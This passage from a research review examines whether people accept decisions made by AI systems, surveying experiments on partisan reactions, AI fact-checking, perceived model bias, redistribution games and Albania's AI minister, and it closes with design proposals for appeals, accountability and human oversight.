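| Willingness to act on the verdict | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Trust in the AI | 0.13 (unclear) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 (unclear) |
| Fairness of the AI | 0.14 (unclear) | 0.24 | – | – |
| Fairness of using an AI | – | – | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Fairness of the recommendation | – | – | 0.13 | 0.12 |

In every experiment, people's willingness to act on the AI's decision depended on whether it matched their own side. The effect on trust was less consistent. In the first and third experiments, people who were more positive about AI in general trusted it more and thought it fairer, but they were not clearly more willing to act on its decision. A person can therefore trust an AI, consider it fair and still resist a decision they dislike. A council that asks residents whether they trust its AI may learn little about how they will behave when a decision goes against them.

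Liu and Moore expected conservatives to be more influenced by whether a verdict matched their politics, but in the first two experiments liberals were. Only about a fifth of those participants were right of centre, so the evidence on conservatives is limited. Participants' own politics also don't fully explain the results, since the first experiment's estimates suggest that even people at the political midpoint were about 0.4 standard deviations more willing to act on liberal verdicts than on conservative ones. This may be because many people think it is worse to discriminate against same-sex couples than to be too hard on polluters.

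An earlier paper on the first two experiments, Liu and Moore (2022), *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions*, reported an effect on willingness to act but none on trust or fairness. The 2025 paper reports effects on all three for the second experiment, using data from almost exactly the same people. The effects on trust and fairness are evidently weak enough to depend on the details of the analysis. The 2025 analysis also assumed from the start that a match probably has a positive effect, and it used the first experiment's results as the starting point for the third, so the three experiments are less independent of each other than they look.

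These results are only indirect evidence about how people react when they lose a decision. Participants had no personal stake in the cases, and the AI triggered an investigation rather than deciding anyone's guilt. The experiments also didn't include a human auditor who reached the same conclusion, so they cannot show whether people are more partisan about AI than about humans. Liu and Moore add that partisan reactions are not always a sign of bias. Someone with good reason to think a judge is fair also has a reason to doubt a system that flags her.

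### The case for AI as a neutral third party

A councillor needs votes, and an arbitrator may hope for more work from one of the parties. An AI doesn't stand for election or own a house affected by the decision, and it can apply the same standard to both sides. If the losers believed this, they would have less reason to blame their loss on favouritism.

In their earlier paper, Liu and Moore give the example of American politicians who have used algorithms to draw voting districts that favour their own party. Other programs could detect this manipulation, but would voters accept the finding if it hurt their own party? If people see AI as neutral, they should be more willing to accept verdicts that contradict their beliefs.

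Fact-checks of political claims are a useful test because they often help one side and embarrass the other. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment in which 645 Americans read misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction from human experts, an AI, a crowd, or experts working with an AI. Partisans considered a correction less credible when it refuted a negative claim about the other party. The University of Florida reports that this bias was weaker when an AI did the fact-checking, and that people also had less trust in stories that helped their own party once an AI had refuted them.

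Other experiments have broadly similar results. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which knowing about an AI's role sometimes made Republicans see less political bias in a fact-check. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) studied 1,450 Republicans and found that AI fact-checks can discourage engagement with misinformation more effectively than traditional ones. However, *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes two experiments with 370 people in the United States and Britain in which AI fact-checkers influenced progressives more than human ones did, but conservatives reacted about the same to both.

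A chatbot can persuade people even when its sources come from the other side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans political headlines to check with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. The left-leaning chatbot relied on outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. An opposing chatbot was less effective only at raising trust in true headlines that were far from the participant's views.

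Participants also changed their minds when the chatbot was wrong or could not reach a conclusion, so people who accept an AI's ruling against their side have not necessarily recognised a good ruling.

### AI fact-checks outside the laboratory

The social media platform X lets users attach corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. It publishes a note only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other rate it as helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI that wrote 1,614 of these notes over three months, each labelled as AI-written. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

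On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes more helpful. But after accounting for differences between individual notes and raters, the AI's advantage was about 10 points on a 100-point scale among raters in the centre and on the left, and only about 1 point among those on the right. Raters' comments suggest they thought the AI used more neutral language and cited better sources.

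Broad agreement was still rare. About 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human notes were rated helpful enough to appear publicly. The AI's figure was lower partly because its notes usually came later and so received fewer ratings.

This is some of the best evidence for the neutral-third-party argument, because real users judged real political posts and could see that an AI had written the notes. But a fact-check doesn't bind anyone, and it usually concerns a question that evidence can answer. Li and Bakker found that the AI did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where there are established authorities to cite. There is no such authority on how much residents' quiet is worth, and people consider AI less suitable for such ideologically charged decisions.

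### Neutral in whose eyes?

An AI without interests of its own can still favour one side's values, and even a balanced AI will not reassure people who think it is biased. For the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

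Participants didn't know which company had made each model, so they were reacting to the answers, not the brand. The models are well over a year old, and newer ones may seem more or less slanted.

Telling a model to be neutral made people, particularly Republicans, see less slant in its answers. This was partly because the models became more ambivalent, which works for a chatbot that explains both sides. An AI with decision power eventually has to choose, for example between a school and a warehouse, and the losing side will then have a reason to call it biased.

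Politicians on the losing side could encourage this suspicion fairly easily. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

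The conversation reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, with one. The warning also lowered the share of people who completely changed their minds from 34 to 22 per cent. People who had read it wrote and argued more, and were less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

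ChatGPT kept most of its influence, so an accusation of bias doesn't make an AI useless. But the participants had read only one short message, and during a real dispute the losers might hear the same accusation every day from people they trust.

The two sides may also prefer different AIs. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks on X. People who asked Grok, a chatbot its developer has promoted as "not woke", were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for its rival Perplexity. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 53 per cent of the time, and in 14 per cent of cases one rated the claim true and the other false.

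In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that when people knew which AI had written a fact-check, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. An AI can evidently acquire a political reputation, and if each side trusts a different AI, they still have to agree on which one will decide.

### Support from the side out of power

People may also want an AI to decide because they expect their opponents to decide if it doesn't. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (2024) reports a survey of 703 Jewish Israelis conducted from 3 to 5 April 2023. Israel's right-wing government had recently announced a plan to increase its power and weaken the courts, and large protests had followed. The researchers compared people on the right, who were 43 per cent of the sample, with those in the centre and on the left.

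The centre-left group was more supportive of using AI in government decisions, felt warmer towards it and considered it more legitimate. In both groups, people who saw AI as more legitimate were more supportive. Other factors differed:

- In the centre-left group, people were more supportive if they thought AI would be useful, felt warm towards it, or felt less able to influence politics.
- On the right, people were more supportive if they were secular or believed that many other Israelis supported AI in government. Those who were readier to adopt new technology were less supportive once the researchers took other attitudes into account.

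The survey could mean that people prefer an AI to a government they fear. But it covered one country under one government, so it cannot separate the effect of being on the left from that of being in opposition. The researchers had expected more support on the left anyway, because people on the left tend to be more open to new things. The two groups also felt equally able to influence politics, so a sense of powerlessness doesn't explain the difference.

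The reasons for support are less certain than the difference itself. The researchers planned to include 29 predictors in each group's analysis, and with that many, one or two would probably look significant by chance. The questions were about AI as a tool for government decisions, so the answers don't show that anyone would accept an AI's decision as binding.

The idea that people out of power are keener on AI would also fit the greater support on the British right, since Labour had taken office four months before that survey. However, trust in the government made no significant difference there. If the idea is right, support for an AI judge or council could shift after an election, with a party that welcomed the AI in opposition coming to resent it in government.

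### What is different about losing to an AI?

When an AI decides against people, they can object to the result, as they could with a human, but they can also object to AI itself. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, found that Germans' feelings about AI affected how they read evidence about its performance. This is motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information in a way that protects existing beliefs.

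In the first of two experiments, 1,692 people saw a table of survey results about parking permits. In one version, 348 applicants were satisfied with human clerks and 98 were dissatisfied, while 202 were satisfied with an AI and 41 were dissatisfied. More applicants were satisfied with the clerks, but a higher share were satisfied with the AI (83 per cent against 78). Other participants saw the numbers swapped, or saw the same numbers for "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

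When the table compared two municipalities, people's attitudes to AI didn't affect whether they chose the right answer. When it compared clerks with an AI, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to be right if the answer strongly suited their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely if the answer strongly contradicted that attitude. Both enthusiasts and sceptics could therefore choose the wrong answer. The second experiment, with 2,464 people, found similar effects when the topic was the safety of self-driving cars. When the topic was predicting whether prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome evidence made people less accurate, but welcome evidence didn't make them more accurate.

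Many participants found the sums hard. Only 52 per cent got the parking question right, about what guessing would produce, and a clearer presentation of the same evidence might leave less room for bias. Still, a council could not count on a successful trial to win over residents who dislike AI. Hemesath and Tepe also tested whether people's views on regulating AI had the same effect, and found that they mattered only in some cases. They note that in earlier research, left–right position explained little of people's views on AI regulation, so attitudes to AI may cut across the two sides of a dispute. Where attitudes do follow those sides, the situation is worse because the losing side may also distrust AI.

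Researchers would have to vary both the decision maker and the result to find out whether an unfavourable decision is harder to accept from an AI than from a human. In an invented example, 80 per cent of winners and 50 per cent of losers accept a council's decision, while 75 per cent of winners and 25 per cent of losers accept the same decision from an AI. With equal numbers of winners and losers, average acceptance would be only 15 points lower for the AI, but it would be 25 points lower among the losers, whose acceptance matters most.

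People who lose a dispute may also have less hope of winning the next one if an AI decides it. A party that loses an election can win the next, and a resident who loses under one council may do better under another. An AI that gives little weight to neighbours' quiet will do so in every dispute until someone changes it, so the same residents could lose over a shelter, then a bus depot and then a prison. Applying the same standard every time helps an AI seem neutral, but people who always lose by that standard have little reason to keep accepting its decisions.

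## What do people do when an AI really decides?

People sometimes choose an algorithm over a human to decide for them when their own money is at stake, even on questions of fairness, where surveys find a lot of resistance to AI. In one experiment on dividing earnings, participants chose the algorithm nearly two-thirds of the time. But participants in a similar experiment preferred a human, so real stakes alone do not make people accept AI. The best-known political case, Albania's AI "minister" for public procurement, does not seem to have decided anything yet.

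### Dividing money between strangers

In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment on whether people want a human or an algorithm to redistribute their earnings. The 192 participants, nearly all students, first earned tokens in three tasks, which represented luck, effort and talent. They could win 100 tokens in a coin toss, earn up to 200 by counting zeros on a screen, and earn another 100 by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. They did not know a token's exact value, only that it would be between 1 and 6 cents.

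The researchers then put participants in pairs, showed them what each had earned, and asked both whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. If they disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted. For each kind of token, the decision maker could leave the earnings alone, split them equally or give them all to one person. The human was an anonymous stranger who received a flat payment and was told only to be fair. The algorithm copied the answers of 506 people in Britain and Germany who had judged the same situations. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by counting zeros and the other had earned none, 76 per cent of those people left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did so 76 per cent of the time.

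Each participant did this with six partners, and participants chose the algorithm in 64 per cent of the 1,152 choices. Those who thought humans were better at making fair decisions chose the human somewhat more often, but the link was statistically weak. Together, participants' measured attitudes and earnings explained very little of who chose what.

Chugunova and Luhan tested whether people chose the algorithm because they expected it to be impartial. They asked everyone at the start which of two paintings they preferred, and told some of them what their partner and the human decision maker had answered. People often favour strangers who share even a trivial taste, so these participants had a reason to suspect the human of bias. They chose the algorithm 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent among those who didn't know. It hardly mattered whether the human shared their own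 taste or their partner's.

Participants may instead have preferred the judgement of several hundred people to that of one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that participants were avoiding the risk of relying on one person, because those who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm. But people who don't mind risk can still think that hundreds of people have a better claim than one to say what is fair.

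### Choosing the algorithm and liking its decisions less

At the end, participants learned who had made each decision and rated its fairness and their satisfaction with it on seven-point scales. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on both than comparable decisions by the algorithm. The difference in fairness is not very reliable, because it was only 0.12 points and not significant in a second analysis that included people who had no choice of decision maker.

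Other things affected fairness ratings much more. Losing tokens lowered them by 0.9 points, and decisions that followed no consistent principle, such as equal shares or reward for effort, scored 1.4 points lower. The algorithm made these inconsistent decisions 13 per cent of the time and humans only 3 per cent, because the algorithm drew its answer separately for each kind of token. A better algorithm could avoid this.

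Participants were more satisfied with the human than with the AI, but in one analysis this difference disappeared among those who lost tokens. The second analysis did not clearly show the same thing, so this is only weak evidence against the worry that people find it harder to accept a loss when an AI decides than when a human does.

Participants were no more satisfied when they got the decision maker they had chosen, and having a choice made no difference to their satisfaction. If a town lets residents vote on whether a council or an AI should choose the shelter site, the losers may therefore resent the result just as much as they would have without the vote.

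### A similar game with the opposite result

Two laboratory experiments with students at a technical university in early 2020 also used real money, but the participants were much less keen on the computer. Pairs of workers earned money by positioning sliders on a screen, and chance doubled one worker's earnings. Other participants had already chosen a rule for sharing the total, but the workers did not know what the rule was. Before starting, each worker could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply it.

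| Workers' choice | First experiment: human can change the rule freely | Second experiment: human loses €10 by changing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 14% |
| Computer that always applies the rule | 18% | 19% |
| No preference, no payment | 27% | 67% |

The workers seemed to value a human's freedom to make an exception, not just the presence of a human. When an exception would cost the human €10, most workers would not pay 10 cents for either option.

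Workers who chose the human may have been hoping for leniency. In the first experiment, workers whose earnings a human would divide positioned 19 sliders on average, while those with the computer positioned 28. Perhaps weaker workers chose the human, or perhaps people worked less hard when they expected leniency. Only 4 of the 20 humans who were free to change the rule did so, which suggests any such hopes were too high. The pattern fits Lyons and colleagues' finding that people want a human reviewer partly because they hope to influence one.

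Both sets of experiments used students, small sums and real payments, so their results probably differ because the options they offered were different. Chugunova and Luhan's algorithm used the fairness judgements of hundreds of people, while the computer in the slider game enforced an unknown rule that it could not change.

Survey respondents do not always prefer humans either, so it would be too simple to say that people reject AI in surveys but accept it in practice. In a survey described by Brookings, about 4,000 people imagined one of four decisions, such as who wins a coffee-shop gift card or whether they must pay a sizable traffic fine. They learned how a human and an algorithm compared on cost, speed, accuracy and the information used, and could then switch from one to the other. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers preferred an algorithm in a range of such scenarios,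 largely because of cost, speed and accuracy.

### A rule that won the vote

Chugunova and Luhan suggest that people would react better to a more consistent algorithm. They cite Democratic AI, a project published in 2022, in which Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used machine learning to find a way of sharing money that most players would vote for.

In each round of the game, four players decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among them. One player often started with more coins than the others. Suppose this player has 10 coins and contributes 2, while the others have 2 coins each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. The table shows what the players would get under three rules designed by humans.

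| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins contributed | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Koster and colleagues trained simulated players to contribute and vote as people had in earlier games, and the AI adjusted its rule until it won the simulated players' votes. The resulting rule was closest to the third rule, but it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Real players then tried both the AI's rule and a human-designed one, and most voted for the AI's.

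The players did not know that an AI had designed one of the rules, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred a human's rule if they had known. The result is similar to those of the blind tests in which people rated GPT-4's moral reasoning highly. It shows that an AI can find a rule people like, but not that people would accept an AI's authority to impose one, since the voters held the decision power throughout.

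A majority can also approve a rule that the losers hate. A rule that favours three poorer players over one richer player could win three to one every time, and the vote would be a poor test of whether the richer player accepts the rule.

### Working for an algorithm

Many people who sell or study AI expect the public to accept it more with experience, but most of the evidence is correlational. In February 2023, the political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested the idea by randomly assigning American workers on Mechanical Turk to a human or an algorithmic boss.

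Workers answered a survey and learned about two possible jobs, one paying $1 and a more attractive one paying $3. A few days later, they read that either an algorithm or a named member of the hiring team had judged which job suited them. Margalit and Raviv had actually assigned the jobs at random, and the work was identical. Several days after that, 1,502 of the workers answered another survey, apparently from a different employer. It asked whether they supported using algorithms instead of humans for public decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and choosing where to build homeless shelters.

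Having an algorithmic boss made no significant difference to workers' answers about AI, even among those it had turned down for the better job. But workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into it. A survey of attitudes can therefore miss a drawback of letting an AI decide, because people may cooperate less without changing their opinion of AI.

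Information did change opinions. The workers' job was to read eight short comments by experts, and Margalit and Raviv randomly varied whether these were mostly about AI's benefits, mostly about its risks, or about fashion. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read about the benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read about the risks were 8 points less likely. Views on food stamps and homeless shelters also shifted, but views on parole hardly changed.

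Even workers who had been sceptical of AI viewed it more favourably after reading comments about its benefits. In Hemesath and Tepe's experiments, by contrast, Germans often misread figures that contradicted their feelings about AI, perhaps because the figures were harder to understand than the comments.

The experiment involved one short job and a $2 difference in pay, and only 15 per cent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, then three months old. Years under an AI's decisions could have a larger effect. People may also see little connection between an AI boss and an AI parole board. Still, Margalit and Raviv assigned the experience at random, so their result is better evidence of its effect than the finding that people who use AI more tend to accept it more.

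### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania became the first country to appoint an AI, Diella, as a minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot for government services. The prime minister, Edi Rama, gave it responsibility for awarding state contracts. According to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, he promised to gradually transfer decisions about these contracts to Diella and so eliminate opportunities for bribery.

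Choosing who wins a public contract would be real decision power, but there is no sign that Diella has had any. The German broadcaster DW reports that Rama holds direct responsibility for the virtual minister. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Diella would only "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had not fully explained how.

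The timetable is also unclear. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected the use of AI in procurement to begin that autumn. An undated government report, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, says she was aiming for autumn of the following year. Both reports imply that the system was not yet in use when she spoke. By mid-November, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, Rama had announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella in a new procurement system, though an assistant would normally inform or recommend rather than decide.

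When Diella appeared on screen in parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, as Fortune (2025) reports. The opposition also disputed the legitimacy of the election and complained that the government had cut the debate short, so the protest was not only about AI.

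There seems to be no published poll of what Albanians think of Diella. Social Europe's *Albania's AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust* argues that many Albanians see the appointment as an empty gesture by a government they increasingly distrust, but this is a commentator's impression. The actor Anila Bisha has sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice without permission. The government denies this.

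The most serious problem is that an AI that cannot take bribes offers little protection if the officials who run it are corrupt. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews reports that the agency's director and deputy director have been charged but not indicted, and that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders.

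### Why people might choose an AI in a game but refuse it in politics

The stakes are the most obvious difference. In Chugunova and Luhan's game, 100 tokens were worth between 1 and 6 euros. A shelter's location affects people's homes and daily lives for years, so it makes sense to be more cautious about who decides. Few parties have used the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for real disputes, though not necessarily because they distrust it. But low stakes can't explain everything, since the students in the slider game also played for small sums and mostly wanted a human.

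Players in these games also don't have to live with a decision for long. Chugunova and Luhan's participants met a new partner each round and finished within 45 minutes, so no decision set a precedent for the next. In Democratic AI, players could try both rules before they voted, but the town can't put the shelter in the school for a month, then in the warehouse, and then ask everyone which they preferred.

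A fair decision is also easier to recognise in a game. Players know exactly what there is to divide, and there are only a few familiar ways to divide it. Chugunova and Luhan's participants did not consider a decision less fair when it followed a principle they didn't share, as long as it followed that principle consistently. People with a strong moral conviction about homelessness would probably be less tolerant. Neighbours and charities may not even agree whether the dispute is about money, safety or a right to shelter.

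The human alternative was also weak. Participants compared the algorithm with an anonymous, unelected stranger whom nobody could question. Residents can lobby a council, appeal against its decisions and vote it out, so someone who prefers an algorithm to a stranger might easily prefer a council to both.

People who distrust their officials should find an AI more attractive. In Albania, 81.5 per cent of people in a 2023 survey considered high-level corruption widespread, according to UNDP's *Presentation of "Trust in Governance 2023" Opinion Poll Findings*. But people who distrust their officials may also distrust any AI that those officials run. This problem hardly arises in an experiment, where participants only have to believe that the researchers described the algorithm honestly.

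Finally, Chugunova and Luhan's participants could not decide for themselves, which was the most popular option in the ninth Global Dialogue. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people paid for a say, though the paper does not test government by algorithm. Participants owed 30 per cent of the money they earned in tax, which would go to charity. They could pay to influence which charity received it, and they paid more for rules that gave them more influence. They also expected other people to vote for charities they liked, so Engel concludes that they mainly wanted a say to get the result they preferred.

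## How should an AI with real decision power be designed?

An AI with real decision power should apply rules written by people, and anyone who loses should be able to have a person review the case. The right to appeal has better experimental support than any other safeguard. Support for the rest ranges from moderate to very weak, though some are worth having for moral or practical reasons even if they don't increase acceptance of the AI. A system can also be popular without deserving it, so designers have to check that the humans in control actually correct its mistakes.

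### Choosing disputes and getting consent

The evidence fairly consistently supports matching an AI's authority to the kind of dispute, though most of it comes from surveys. People were more open to AI for patent claims than for custody battles, and for routine administration than for decisions that require discretion. Liu and Xu propose three levels of authority based on risk. An AI would decide low-risk matters, such as basic customer support, by itself. For medium-risk tasks, such as content moderation, it would make proposals under compulsory human supervision, and for high-risk ones, such as surgery, it would only assist.

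In political and moral disputes, designers should consider more than risk when deciding how much power to give an AI. They should also ask whether anyone could show that a decision was wrong by a standard both sides accept, and whether anyone could undo it. If both answers are yes, it is reasonable to let the AI decide, subject to appeal. An advertiser may care as much about losing an advert for fake watches as another user does about losing a post about immigration, but people mostly agree on what a fake watch is. Residents who disagree about where to put a homeless shelter share no such standard, and moving a shelter is expensive, so there the AI should at most draft a compromise. This is a judgement, but it fits people's reluctance to let AI make the rules.

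Getting the parties' consent beforehand may increase acceptance less than one would expect. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment on dividing earnings, having a choice of decision maker did not make participants more satisfied with the result. The case for consent is therefore mainly moral, because people who freely agreed to a process have less reason to complain that it was imposed on them. A clause buried in a long contract doesn't achieve this. A town can't get every resident's consent, so the nearest substitute is a vote on the procedure. The vote should set an end date for the AI's authority, so that residents who come to regret the AI don't have to campaign to remove it.

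### Who has the final say, and who answers for mistakes?

There is moderate evidence that people accept AI decisions more readily when humans have the final say, but much less evidence on who those humans should be. A 2025 experiment in China partly addresses this question. Its 978 participants imagined that they were about to receive a welfare payment. An AI calculated the amount, staff at the social security bureau confirmed it, and a supervisory group oversaw the process. The researchers randomly varied whether this group consisted of citizens, experts or political leaders, and whether the staff, the company that developed the AI, or the AI itself had to answer to it. Each participant read three versions and rated their trust, their acceptance and the fairness of the decision on seven-point scales.

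Participants gave the highest ratings when the staff had to answer for the decision and when citizens oversaw it. Trust was about 0.3 points higher when the staff had to answer for the decision than when the developer did, and lowest when the AI did. Oversight by citizens scored 0.12 points higher than oversight by political leaders and 0.18 points higher than oversight by experts, though the researchers had expected experts to score higher than citizens. They suspect that people in China see experts as close to the government, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

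These differences are small, at most about 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers also excluded about four in ten of the people they recruited, mostly for failing an attention check. Nothing went wrong in the scenario. The researchers expect people to care more about accountability after a failure, which is plausible, but they did not test this. Since staff confirmed the payment in every version, the experiment can't show how people would react if an AI decided alone.

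In the sixth Global Dialogue, most participants thought the companies that build AI should bear the main responsibility for what it does. This seems to conflict with the Chinese result, but perhaps people want the company to pay for a faulty product and the official who used it to explain a decision about their money. A town could do both by naming an official who must explain each decision in public, and by requiring the developer to give that official the AI's records and compensate people for technical faults.

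The evidence for offering an appeal is stronger, because people valued the chance to challenge a decision in both the British permit experiment and the study of loan decisions. How to run the appeal is more a matter of judgement. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking that a different judge re-examines the case. It also warns against measuring an appeals process by the number of appeals alone, because people may not know how to appeal or may fear that appealing will count against them.

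The 2023 survey shows that people don't want an AI that does whatever its maker wants, but it is less clear about who they think should write the AI's instructions. One reasonable arrangement would be for elected or randomly selected people to write the rules and for the company to turn those rules into instructions that anyone can read. The company could still change the AI's behaviour through training without changing the instructions, so an outside auditor should run the same test cases before and after each update.

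### Reasons that a loser can check

An explanation can make people trust an AI without helping them find its mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while evidence they could check for themselves made them rely on such recommendations less. The system that Worledge and colleagues built for a Los Angeles court therefore attaches quotes from the case file to each recommendation. If it reports that a debtor last paid in December 2022, the reviewer can open the page with that date.

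This is fairly good support for giving professional reviewers reasons they can check. The support is weaker for losing parties, who may lack the time and training to use such reasons. However, the experiments on AI judges suggest that people also consider a decision fairer when it is easy to interpret.

Quotes are most useful for checking facts. When the result depends on how much weight the decision gives to the neighbours' quiet, the AI should also state in its reasons what that weight is, who set it, and whether a different weight would change the result. The charities would then know whether to appeal against a factual mistake or campaign to change the rule.

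The case for making an AI's first decision reversible rests mostly on common sense. Reversing a decision helps little once the harm is done. A platform can hide a post instead of deleting it, and a town can rent a building for six months before converting it. But some temporary decisions do permanent damage. If a platform hides a candidate's posts for the last three days of an election campaign, restoring them after it ends does the candidate little good.

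### An example: a disputed post

Suppose that, during the argument about the shelter, a neighbour writes on a large social media platform that it "will fill this street with vermin". The platform bans posts that degrade a group of people. One of the charities reports the post because it thinks he is calling homeless people vermin, but he says he meant rats. The table shows how the platform could handle the dispute and how much support each option has.

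| Stage | What happens | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A panel of 50 randomly selected users writes the rule, and the company publishes the AI's instructions | Survey evidence against company control; judgement about the panel |
| Complaint | Both sides have a day to comment before the AI decides | Experiments in which a hearing made AI courts seem fairer; judgement about the time limit |
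| First decision | The AI either leaves the post up or hides it without deleting it | Judgement |
| Reasons | Both sides receive the rule, the words the AI relied on and two similar past cases | Some evidence, mostly from legal cases |
| Appeal | Either side can ask for a trained reviewer, who records a view before seeing the AI's decision | Good evidence for an appeal; judgement about hiding the AI's decision |
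| Final say | Three panel members decide any case that the rule doesn't settle, and the company must obey | Moderate evidence for a human final say; weak evidence for citizens |
| Follow-up | The panel can rewrite the rule, and the company publishes how often reviewers reverse the AI | Judgement |

Suppose the AI hides the post and cites the word "vermin". The neighbour appeals and points to three earlier posts in which he complained about rats near the school's bins. The reviewer reads the whole conversation, decides he probably meant rats, and restores the post. The charity may still dislike the decision, but it can read the same three posts and see the reason for it.

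Now suppose he admits that he meant the people, and argues that a platform shouldn't censor political opinions. There is no factual mistake to correct, so the reviewer sends the case to the panel. The panel can uphold the AI's decision or change the rule for everyone. Meta accepted a similar limit on its own power when it set up its Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. But the board's members are appointed experts and public figures, and its policy recommendations are only advisory.

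This design gives the AI more power than Liu and Xu would, because its decisions take effect without a human's approval. Careful human review of every decision would take too many people. To use invented numbers, if the platform gets 100,000 complaints a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, about 2,400 people would each have to spend seven hours a day reviewing. If only 3 per cent of decisions led to an appeal, about 70 reviewers could give each appeal the same ten minutes. Having a smaller group review appeals carefully is probably a better safeguard than having a large group rush through every decision.

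The drawback is that nobody reviews a mistake unless someone appeals. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the related point that human oversight depends partly on the reviewers' competence and partly on which outputs reach them. People sleeping rough are less likely than a charity to report a post that degrades them, or to appeal if the AI leaves it up. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

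In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, and it bars them from settling those complaints solely by automated means. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but the platform doesn't have to follow that body's decision. Making the panel's rulings binding would therefore go further than the law requires.

### Acceptance is not proof that a system deserves it

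These findings show what makes people accept an AI system, and the main objection to designing one around them is that people can accept a bad system. In the eight-country experiment on hiring, reminders of human bias were enough to make AI look better. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Florian Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may emphasise human shortcomings rather than demonstrate that a specific system is fair.

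Human review could mislead the public in the same way. If the platform's reviewers uphold the AI in 995 of every 1,000 appeals, users can't tell from this figure alone whether the AI is excellent or the reviewers agree with whatever it decides.

The Los Angeles court shows that human approval can be a formality even without AI. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the company suing them can request a default judgment, a win without a trial. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 such requests. The court had granted them all, although 6 had defects serious enough that it should have refused. Its staff spend an average of four minutes on a case, which has about 55 pages of documents and more than a dozen requirements to check.

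Worledge and colleagues then tested whether people with more time would correct an AI. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the AI's recommendations. Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26 per cent faster. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on issues that students without the AI had got right. On six of the seven legal requirements, students with the AI were one to three percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, though the researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant.

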